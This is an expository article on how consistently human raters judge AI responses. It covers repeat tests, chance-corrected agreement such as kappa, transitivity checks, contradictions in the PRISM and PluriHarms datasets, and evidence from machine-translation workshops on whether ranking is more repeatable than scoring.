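# How rating protocols affect a human rater's consistency in judging AI responses

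## What does it mean for a rater to be consistent, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that answers a written request, the prompt, with a written response. Most prompts have no answer key, so developers ask people, called raters, to judge the responses. Raters may be crowd workers, experts or ordinary users. They usually either pick the better of two responses to the same prompt (pairwise comparison) or score one response alone, often on a five-point scale (pointwise rating). The protocol is everything fixed about the task: the question, the answer options, the instructions, the training and the schedule.

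Developers use these judgments to train models and to rank them. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe its three stages. Raters compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers tune the language model to earn a higher predicted reward. A reward model typically gives each response a number R. In the standard formula, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out, a rater prefers response A to response B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)). The function σ equals one half when the two responses have the same R, and approaches 1 as R(A) rises above R(B). Ranking is simpler, since researchers can count how often each model's responses win.

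Both uses treat a judgment as a measurement of the response, but the same person often gives a different answer the second time. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that, on language tasks such as spotting offensive posts, crowd workers changed about a quarter of their labels after two weeks.

### Consistency, agreement and validity

Suppose a user asks what year people first walked on the Moon. Response A gives 1969 in one sentence, and Response B gives 1968 in three polished paragraphs. One rater always picks the longer response, so she picks B today and again next month. Another rater checks the date and picks A both times.

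Within-rater consistency is the degree to which one rater gives the same judgment when shown the same material again, and both raters here are fully consistent. Between-rater agreement is the degree to which different raters give the same judgment on the same material, and these two do not agree at all on this pair. Validity is the degree to which a judgment measures the quality it is meant to measure. If the question was about accuracy, the first rater is perfectly consistent but wrong. Hiring ten more people with her habit would raise between-rater agreement but make the data worse.

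Ghafouri and colleagues imagine a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", while someone else reads it as "emotionally supportive". This rater can pass any repeat test because the preference is real and stable, even though it is for the wrong quality. James (2026) argues in *Counting on Consensus* that simplistic or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement among a group of raters. Consistency therefore doesn't prove that judgments are valid, although a rater's inconsistency limits how valid they can be.

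Data also show that raters can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight raters scored how similar two AI responses were, once for meaning and once for form. Different raters agreed much less about meaning than about form (0.33 against 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet when the same raters repeated their judgments, they gave exactly the same score on 19 of 24 repeats for meaning and 18 of 24 for form. The counts are small, and similarity is easier to judge than quality, but we would expect this pattern if each rater had a settled idea of "same meaning" and those ideas differed.

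Abercrombie and colleagues tried to use that contrast to diagnose why raters disagree. If raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably a matter of perspective. If they also disagree with themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or hard, or the raters were careless. Raters should rarely agree with each other while changing their own answers, though a public shift in values between the two sessions could cause this. In the scheme's first test, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels did not explain the agreement figures (p = 0.26), and the researchers barely agreed on the labels.

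A reliable total is weak evidence about either quantity. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising inside AI responses, collected votes for A, B or a tie, split them randomly into halves, and compared the preferences estimated from each half. The split-half reliability was 0.966 without advertising labels and 0.975 with them. This shows that the average is reproducible, but an average can be reproducible even when individual raters are inconsistent. If 101 raters each independently picked A with probability 0.6, each would contradict themselves on 48% of repeats, but the majority would favour A about 98% of the time.

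### Running a repeat test

The direct way to measure within-rater consistency is to show a rater the same item twice. Repeat agreement is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same answer both times. A reversal occurs when a rater prefers response A on one occasion and response B on another. Few researchers run this test. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported such a test. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little detail to work out the delay between ratings, and most of the others repeated items within the same session.

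The delay between the two ratings matters because a rater who remembers their first answer can repeat it. Suppose a rater judging each pair afresh would match their earlier answer 68% of the time, but they remember and repeat that answer on a quarter of the pairs. Their measured consistency would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68, or 76%. Mixing the repeated pairs with new items and hiding the earlier answers reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

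It is not well established how long raters remember AI responses. Radiologists have studied the problem for longer, since they often read the same scan under two conditions. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, report that readers still recognised images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days, and that a gap of 50 days removed conscious memory. The median gap in the experiments they reviewed was 14 days. An AI response with an odd joke in it is probably easier to recognise than one chest radiograph among forty. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters judged answers to queries from their own chat histories, and three days was probably not long enough to forget them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* placed at least 12 other items, or about nine minutes of rating, between an item and its repeat.

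Studies of text ratings provide some similar evidence. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), workers scored 180 words and phrases twice for positive or negative feeling, with gaps from a few minutes to a few days. The workers contradicted themselves more as the gap grew. They may have forgotten their earlier scores or slowly changed how they used the scale, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

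A longer delay between rating sessions is not always better, because a rater's opinions may change in the meantime. *Development of a Four‐Language Questionnaire to Investigate Environmental Risk Factors*, on a survey for owners of dogs with skin disease, states the usual rule that the delay should be long enough to prevent a memory effect but short enough to avoid genuine changes. A rater who learns between sessions that a medical claim is false ought to reverse a preference that depended on it. Suppose a rater would show 82% repeat agreement with opinions unchanged, but has truly switched sides on a tenth of the pairs. Measured agreement would then be 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 76%, and the score alone would not show whether the six-point drop came from changed opinions or carelessness. For most AI responses, one or two weeks seems a fair compromise, since few people change their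 view of a cover letter in that time. The risk of genuine change is higher for political or medical material.

The second showing should also swap left and right. A rater who always picks the left-hand response scores 100% on an unswapped test and 0% on a swapped one. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), an AI model compared edited videos, and its repeated verdicts agreed 83–87% of the time when the order stayed the same. But it preferred the human-made edit in 55.6% of comparisons when that edit was in one position and 20.2% when it was in the other. The size of the bias may differ in people, but an unswapped test can hide it in any rater. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons of AI responses with the options flipped, and human verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. A careful design swaps a random half of the repeats. The difference in agreement between the halves then estimates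 position bias, and the unswapped half shows the inconsistency that position doesn't explain.

The number of repeated items limits how precisely consistency can be measured. With three repeats per person, as in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, an individual rater can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even the pooled result for overall similarity, 16 exact matches out of 24, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 82%. If a rater's true repeat agreement is 75%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 72 repeats. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, a study of feeling expressed in sentences, gave each participant that many seven days after the first session. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 75 repeats in total from ten people, which is enough for a rough group figure but far too few to compare individuals.

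Measuring consistency with repeated items costs money, because repeating a tenth of the items takes about a tenth of the rater's time and adds no new material. Some raters also drop out before a second session. Of the 30 workers who started Abercrombie and colleagues' study, 16 finished both rounds, and those who return may well be the more careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, so nobody can calculate rater consistency for much of the existing data.

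### What a repeat rate implies about a single choice

In a forced choice, where the rater must pick one response, a simple model connects repeat agreement to the steadiness of each pick. Let the rater pick A with probability p on every occasion, and let the second pick be independent of the first. The rater picks A twice with probability p × p, and B twice with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Repeat agreement is the sum:

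r = p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.5, the rater is choosing at random and r is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%. At p = 0.8, r is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. At p = 0.9, r is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. A rater who favours the same response nine times in ten will therefore still reverse on 18% of repeats, because the less likely choice can occur on either of the two occasions.

Multiplying out gives r = 1 − 2p(1 − p), and solving for p gives the inverse:

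p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The larger root of the formula is p, the probability that the rater picks the response they favour. Repeat agreement of 75% corresponds to p of about 0.85. The formula has no solution below 50%, so agreement well below 50% means the picks were not independent. If the test swapped the order of the responses, the first cause to suspect is a habit of picking the response in a particular position.

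A reversal is not necessarily a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth recording, though that person's repeat agreement is only 62.5%. The reward formula also allows for weak preferences, because p depends on the distance between the two responses. The same rater will therefore look more consistent on lopsided pairs than on close ones, so repeat agreement depends on the pairs as well as the rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences that the participant's stored memories could account for. Its repeat agreement of 68% may well be higher than a random sample of pairs would have given.

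An average over pairs can also hide differences between raters. A rater with p = 0.85 on every pair shows 75% repeat agreement. So does a rater who is certain about half the pairs and picks at random on the rest, even though that rater's average p is only 0.75. The difference matters to a developer, who could drop the second rater's random answers if they could be identified. Showing each pair a third time doesn't distinguish the two raters, because both would give three identical answers on 62.5% of pairs. The rates diverge only at the fourth viewing, by about three percentage points.

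### Correcting for chance

A repeat rate of 50% is worthless from a two-option protocol and quite respectable from a five-option one. Two random answers match half the time with two equally likely options, a third of the time with three and a fifth of the time with five. Kappa is the usual correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 for two raters labelling the same items. For a repeat test, the two sets of labels come from one rater's two sessions. The same raw figure of 70% then means three different things:

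| Answer options | Chance agreement if all are equally likely | Kappa at 70% observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two (A or B) | 50% | 0.40 |
| Three (A, B or tie) | 33% | 0.55 |
| Five (a five-point scale) | 20% | 0.63 |

Switching from two options to five could lower a rater's raw percentage agreement even if their chance-corrected agreement rises. Raw percentages alone are therefore weak evidence of which protocol makes raters more consistent.

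Raters do not use all options equally, although the table assumes they do. James explains that Bennett's S is the coefficient that makes this assumption. Cohen's kappa instead estimates chance agreement from how often each set of labels uses each option, and Fleiss' kappa, which is used for larger groups, estimates it from the pooled frequencies. If a rater calls a tie on 10% of pairs and splits the rest evenly between the two responses, chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10², or 41.5%. The kappa for 70% observed agreement is then 0.49, down from 0.55 under equal use.

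Raw agreement and kappa can change by different amounts because kappa corrects for chance agreement. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) measured between-rater agreement on translations with a tie option. Raters gave the same label 45% of the time in one condition and 50% in another, but kappa rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. In a third condition, agreement was 55% and kappa was 0.32. Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, ranged from roughly 34% to 42%. Raters used ties at very different rates; in one set of 50 items, one rater called no ties and another called 15. The same arithmetic applies when one rater judges the same AI responses twice.

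Kappa stops being informative when raters give nearly every item the same answer. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was zero because chance agreement at those acceptance rates is also 99.5%. For the same data, Bennett's S is 0.99, and Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to behave better when one answer dominates, is above 0.99. All three coefficients are calculated correctly. The two people hardly ever disagreed, but because they accepted nearly everything, their answers give almost no evidence that they can tell a good pair from a bad one.

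In preference data, the same judgments can give different values of kappa depending on how the answers are coded. Suppose a rater prefers the new model to the old one on 90% of pairs in each session, and makes the same choice both times on 90% of pairs. If the answers are coded as "new" and "old", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and kappa is 0.44. If the two responses in each pair are instead called 1 and 2 at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. Under the random coding, kappa in the forced-choice model is (2p − 1)², which gives 0.36 at p = 0.8 and 0.64 at p = 0.9.

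On a five-point scale, a rater's repeated scores can differ by one point or by several. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a third of the repeated scores for overall similarity changed, but none by more than one point. Unweighted kappa treats a change from 4 to 3 the same as a change from 5 to 1. Weighted kappa penalizes smaller changes less, but its value depends on whether the penalty grows with the distance between the scores or with the square of that distance. Anyone comparing protocols needs the raw percentage agreement and the frequency of each answer as well as the kappa coefficient.

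### Checking for cycles instead of repeats

Repeated judgments are expensive to collect, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposed a consistency check that does not need them. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If the rater chooses C over A instead, the preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three responses fits them. The check requires a judgment on each pair among three responses to the same prompt. These judgments fit into one session, and because no pair appears twice, the rater has no earlier answer to the same pair to remember.

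A rater is more likely to pass a transitivity test by chance than a repeat test. Three forced choices can come out in eight ways, and only two of them are cycles, so a rater who chooses at random passes on 75% of triples. With a tie option, 13 of the 27 possible patterns are transitive, and the random rater's pass rate falls to 48%. Amidei uses these figures as chance agreement in the kappa formula and concludes that the measure does not suit forced choice. A rater who is transitive on 90% of triples gets a kappa of 0.60 under forced choice and 0.81 with ties allowed.

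Under the model from the repeat test, checking for cycles is less sensitive than repeating comparisons. Suppose a rater truly ranks A above B above C, and each forced choice follows that ranking with probability p. One cycle needs two correct picks and one wrong one, with probability p²(1 − p), and the other needs two wrong picks and one correct one, with probability p(1 − p)². The total is p(1 − p), half the reversal rate of 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, the rater produces cycles on 16% of triples and reversals on 32% of repeats, even though a triple takes three judgments and a repeat takes two. In practice, cycles are even rarer because A and C usually lie further apart than A and B or B and C, so the rater seldom gets that pair wrong.

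Researchers have applied the check to AI answers, mostly to study AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of preferences over long answers, found violation rates from 4.7% to 15.3% among the AI judges it tested. It also notes that some triples cannot be tested. If a rater prefers B to both A and C, no cycle can form, whichever of A and C the rater prefers. A rater who chooses at random produces cycles on 25% of all triples, but on 50% of those where the first two judgments form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Violation rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies treat untestable triples differently.

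A cycle is not always an error. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that human preferences can be genuinely intransitive. The most likely cause, which Amidei describes, is that a rater compares two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. He therefore considers the transitivity check less suitable for broad criteria such as "overall quality", which most protocols for AI responses use. A rater can just as easily judge poorly without creating cycles. One who always picks the longer response will never create a cycle, and neither will one who ranks by length one week and by politeness the next, provided that each set of three responses is judged within a single week. Only a repeat test would detect the rater who switches criteria, and neither test would detect the one who always favors length.

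## How often do raters contradict their own earlier judgments?

Few researchers have measured how often raters contradict themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers on the subject, over half of them about machine translation. Most authors who gave a reason for repeating items mentioned quality control, and none suggested that a rater's changes of mind might be informative in themselves.

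In the two-week repeat test by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 crowd workers labelled 50 short texts twice for each of four tasks. Overall, they gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases. The last column below corrects for chance agreement, assuming that workers used all the options equally often.

| Task | Options | Repeat agreement | Kappa, if options are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
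| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 0.49 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 3 | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3 | 72.6% | 0.59 |
| Does a given expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 0.61 |

These figures probably overstate how often raters contradict themselves on ordinary text, because the researchers picked texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. But raters can disagree just as much about pairs of AI responses, since developers often compare two competent answers.

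The inconsistency was spread across workers rather than concentrated in a few. Individual repeat agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If all workers were equally consistent and each labeled 200 texts, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. Dropping the least consistent worker would have raised the average by less than half a point. Workers contradicted their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time, while two different workers disagreed on 33.3% of labels. Much of the disagreement between workers may therefore come from each worker's own inconsistency.

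### Contradictory scores in AI feedback data

To check for contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for material that one person had, in effect, scored twice. PRISM records people's scores out of 100 for AI responses in conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests.

Of the pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person, 136 of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent, meaning the two scores differed by 15 points or more. To find similar prompts, the researchers used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms.

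They then narrowed the inconsistent PRISM pairs to cases where a person had scored the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. Forty-four cases remained, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" on three occasions, and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Meaning | Example |
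|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The rater has no real preference but has to answer | A correct explanation of geocaching scored 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater misreads the response or misunderstands the task | A response that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
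| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | The rater has a real view that is still forming | An AI's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The types call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, for example, but keep genuine preferences as training data.

The sorting is hard to verify because the researchers inferred what a rater was thinking from the content of the exchange. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, but they had treated such content as giving no plausible basis for a preference. The same person could also score "Hi there!" at 100 because nothing is wrong with it, 50 because it is ordinary, or 10 because it has not yet helped with anything. That person may be unsure how to use the scale but still always prefer the friendly greeting to a rude one.

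Raters can change their scores without changing which response they prefer. Someone who scores two responses 90 and 70 today, and 70 and 50 next month, has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the first response. Smaller changes can reverse the preference, as when scores of 80 and 75 become 74 and 79.

### How many of these pairs were true repeats?

Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. So in about half of the pairs, the person scored two different responses and may have had a reason to prefer one. Even identical responses can deserve different scores in different conversations, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. For example, "You're welcome!" is a better ending to a conversation that solved the user's problem than to one that didn't.

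The rate of contradiction can't be calculated from the 44 exact repeats either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Estimating it would also require the number of exact repeats with similar scores. Given the 683 pairs, the rate for exact repeats could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%.

PRISM also has two very different inconsistency rates, 19.9% when all raters' pairs are pooled and 56.4% for the median rater. Some of the gap could arise because raters contribute unequal numbers of pairs. Suppose 9 of one rater's 90 pairs are inconsistent, and two other raters each have one inconsistent pair out of two. The pooled rate is then about 12%, while the median rater's rate is 50%.

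The two rates more likely come from different sets of pairs. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same 0.9 threshold, and 54.9% of them are inconsistent, close to the median. The reported average gap of 23.7 points also doesn't fit the smaller set well. Only 136 of its 683 pairs have gaps of 15 points or more, so those 136 would have to average at least 59 points for the whole set to average 23.7. The 44 that the researchers examined averaged 35.

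The larger set seems to match prompts alone, so it would include different responses to the same prompt. A rater who gives a good response 90 and a bad one 40 is doing the job properly, so the 56.4% figure is poor evidence of how often raters contradict themselves.

The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of related requests, and nobody scored an identical prompt twice. The researchers judged that four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one request asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asks about 14- to 16-year-olds.

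The appendix has enough detail to recount the 240 inconsistent observations. In about 106, the person scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. In 31, the person scored the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. Another 82 involve requests with equivalent meanings, and the remaining 21 or so appear to have gaps of exactly 15 points. For the equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of observations and by more than 30 points in 17%.

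Even those figures measure how much scores change when a request is reworded, not whether a rater gives the same request the same score twice. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But the group scored the reworded version 15 points lower on average, which suggests many people read it as a milder request. On two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart.

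The 15-point threshold also affects the rates. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score changes. If changes follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% will exceed one standard deviation however consistent the raters are. The gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent requests are better evidence of a problem.

### Dropping the less consistent raters

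Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To identify these raters, they used three AI models to sort prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variance by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from that person's ratings, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency. They did not use the paired requests to decide who was inconsistent.

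The researchers simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 points as the cutoff for "harmful". They compared draws from all raters with draws from only the half with lower ratios.

Measuring consistency by how little a rater's scores vary within a theme can penalize careful judgment. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-injury and 95 to a request that encourages it has good reason to score them differently, but looks less consistent than a rater who gives every prompt about self-injury 80.

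The effect may also be smaller than the headline figure. In the appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the low-ratio half remains, and 11 flip when only the high-ratio half remains. In a set of 150 prompts, those would be 11.3% and 7.3%. They add up to 18.6%, so the headline figure may combine both filters. According to the abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves' averages. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

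The two halves do differ in strictness. People with lower ratios rated requests as more harmful (ratio and average rating correlated at −0.65), so a developer who filters raters this way would get a stricter standard of harm, whether or not the remaining labels are more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Could carelessness explain the contradictions?

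Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness does not explain all of raters' contradictions. People who skim will contradict themselves even if they have settled preferences, but the researchers report that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They add that contradictions vary with wording and content, which random carelessness would not explain.

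The argument from content is weak because raters probably skim some kinds of content more than others. Greetings and thanks made up 18 of the 44 exact repeats, and a bored rater has little reason to think hard about those. And passing an attention check shows only that the rater was reading at that moment.

However, carelessness would have to be very common to explain all the changes that Abercrombie and colleagues observed. If workers always repeated their answers when attentive and picked at random otherwise, they would have to pick at random on about 30% of all judgments to produce the 74.4% repeat agreement on the offensive-language task. Every worker had a 100% approval rate on the recruitment platform, so carelessness on that scale seems unlikely, although the researchers accept that inattention may play a part.

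*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* provides evidence that attentive people also change their answers. Some of the pairs its raters scored for similarity were two copies of the same response, and the raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgments and never went below 4 out of 5. Yet they changed 5 to 8 of their 24 repeated scores on each question.

### Planned repeat tests on AI responses

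Those similarity scores were steadier than the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, since none moved by more than one point. The different scales explain part of this contrast. One point on a five-point scale is a quarter of the range, so every one-point change would count as inconsistent under a threshold of 15 points in 100. By that standard, 21% to 33% of the similarity scores were inconsistent, similar to the rates Ghafouri and colleagues report. The remaining difference is that PRISM and PluriHarms also had larger changes.

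Similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than preference. A rater can compare the two responses and check whether they make the same points. To state a preference, a rater must also decide how much accuracy, brevity and tone matter, and may weigh them differently next time. The order of the responses also matters less for similarity, because two responses are equally similar in either order. The similarity guidelines defined all five scores, gave three worked examples, and told raters not to consider which response was better. The short gap between repeats may also have helped raters give the same score.

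Experts were fairly consistent with themselves in a test reported in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026). Five researchers scored 35 answers, including five duplicates, from an AI assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca. They chose one of three labels on each of four criteria, such as completeness and relevance. The labels they gave the duplicates matched the ones they gave the originals 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

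The rating screen showed what each answer should contain, which probably made the task easier. The test also included only 25 repeated readings, five for each of five people. Agreement between raters was lower, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three criteria.

*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) repeated three items for each of three people judging AI-generated images. Eight of the nine repeated labels matched the same person's earlier label, but with so few repeats, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 98%.

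When raters compare the same AI responses twice, the share of preferences they repeat ranges from 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* to over 90% in PARIKSHA. The tests used different material and raters, so neither figure is a safe estimate for a new project.

Even experts can contradict their own earlier judgments when a task calls for interpretation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Within-rater kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels, even though the expert had designed the labelling scheme. We can't estimate the rate for AI responses from one expert's reading of myths, but judging the quality of AI responses also involves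 interpretation.

AI judges also contradict themselves. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on identical prompts. On 761 conversations from MT-bench, where the judge picks one of two chatbots or calls a tie, agreement between a model's own runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of conversations, so two of its runs agreed on average between 61% and 74% of the time. More recent models were more consistent on the drug-discovery answers that Granqvist and colleagues used, where Fleiss' kappa across three runs was 0.76 for GPT-5 and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. Turning off a model's random sampling makes it repeat its verdicts but doesn't make them more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked models whether summaries matched their sources, the best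 judge's balanced accuracy was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% in an average sampled run, and 80.6% in the majority vote of three sampled runs.

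## Is comparing two responses more repeatable than scoring each one?

The contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms were changes in scores, and scoring depends on a standard that the rater has to remember. To score consistently, a rater who gives a response 4 out of 5 needs to have the same idea of what a 4 looks like next week. In a pairwise comparison, the other response is the reference point, and it is the same every time the pair comes up.

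Suppose a rater thinks Response A deserves 3.6 and Response B deserves 3.8, and rounds both to 4. A week later she is stricter and thinks each deserves 0.2 less, so A rounds to 3 while B still rounds to 4. A developer who converts her scores into preferences would see a tie turn into a win for B. If the developer had asked her to compare the two directly, she could have picked B both times.

The size of this benefit depends on how quickly the rater's standard changes. If she scores both responses within a few minutes, she is about equally strict with each, and the strictness mostly cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. It doesn't cancel if she scores them days apart. For example, suppose a rater picks her favoured response in 80% of direct comparisons, which gives repeat agreement of 68%. If she instead scores the responses on separate days, and her standard varies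 as much as her impression of each response does, the variance of the difference between her scores doubles. If the random variation follows a bell curve and the scale is fine enough to avoid ties, she ranks the pair her usual way only 72% of the time, and repeat agreement falls to 60%.

Comparison may be less repeatable when two responses have different merits, as they often do. One answer to a medical question may be accurate but curt, while the other is kind and thorough but contains a small mistake. A rater can score both at 4 without deciding whether the second answer's kindness and thoroughness outweigh its mistake. To choose between them, she has to decide, and she may decide differently next time.

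Denkowski and Lavie, in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, give an example of three translations that differ by a single word, which one system mistranslates, another drops, and a third leaves in the original language. They report that judges largely fail to rank such translations consistently. Long sentences are also hard to rank consistently, because judges break them into phrases for comparison and can't reproduce the same breakdown later. Most AI responses are much longer than a sentence, so this problem may well be worse for them.

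These are participants' reports from translation evaluations, not experimental results. Scoring doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty either. If a translation of a long sentence leaves out the word "not", a judge still has to decide whether it keeps most of the meaning or none of it.

### The 2007 translation workshop

The best direct evidence on within-rater consistency comes from machine translation. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) reports on a competition between systems that translated to and from English. More than 100 people, including competitors, volunteers and a few paid judges, spent 330 hours evaluating the translations. Each screen showed the original sentence, a human translation for reference, and up to five machine translations.

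The judges worked in three formats, in random order. In one, they scored each translation on five-point scales for fluency and adequacy (how much of the reference's meaning it kept). In another, they ranked whole translations from best to worst. In the third, they ranked only the translations of a highlighted phrase of up to 15 words. Each judge saw 10% of the items twice.

The researchers measured consistency in ranking by splitting each ranking into pairs and checking whether the judge repeated the order or tie for each pair. They converted the scores into pairs in the same way.

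| Format | Repeat agreement | Within-rater kappa | Between-rater kappa | Time per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency scores | 63.0% | 0.537 | 0.250 | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Adequacy scores | 57.4% | 0.468 | 0.226 | (included above) |
| Fluency scores, recoded as pairs | 69.0% | 0.535 | 0.281 | |
| Adequacy scores, recoded as pairs | 69.6% | 0.544 | 0.307 | |
| Ranking sentences | 74.9% | 0.623 | 0.373 | 20 seconds |
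| Ranking short phrases | 82.5% | 0.738 | 0.540 | 11 seconds |

Judges were more consistent with themselves when they ranked translated sentences than when they scored them. Converting the scores to pairwise comparisons removes score changes that don't affect the order of the translations. This conversion closed about half of the gap in kappa for adequacy and none of it for fluency, so ranking remained ahead by 0.08 to 0.09.

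The size of that remaining lead depends on how often judges called ties, which the instructions allowed. The kappas were calculated as if verdicts for A, verdicts for B and ties were equally common. If judges called ties on only 10% of pairs when ranking, the ranking kappa would fall from 0.62 to 0.57. The recoded scores could well contain more ties, since many translations get the same score on a five-point scale. If a third of those pairs were ties, their kappa would stay at about 0.54, and ranking's lead would shrink to about 0.03. In raw agreement, ranking leads by five or six percentage points.

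Graham, Baldwin and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* that ranking asked judges one question instead of two, and had them order translations instead of rating them on a scale. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes. One may have made judges less consistent while the other more than made up for it.

The workshop's judges also had unusually clear points of comparison when scoring, because they saw several translations together, next to a reference translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that many judges used the scales to rank the translations. Raters who score AI responses often see one response at a time and have no reference answer, so their scores could be less repeatable than the workshop's, which would make the advantage of comparison larger.

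Shortening the text improved consistency more than changing the format did. Judges reached a kappa of 0.738 when they ranked phrases, 0.115 higher than when they ranked sentences, although both tasks were comparisons. Including phrases that the systems translated identically would have raised the kappa for phrases to 0.762. A developer might get a similar gain by asking raters to compare single paragraphs or single steps of a calculation. However, a rater who sees only a paragraph can't tell whether the whole response answers the question.

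Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended ranking partly because it was faster. But the 26 seconds for scoring produced two scores, so each score took about 13 seconds, less than the 20 seconds a judge spent on each translation when ranking. Ranking saved time by producing many comparisons at once. Judges took about 100 seconds to rank five translations, which gave ten pairwise comparisons at ten seconds each. A rater who sees only two responses at a time doesn't save this time, because each new pair brings more text to read.

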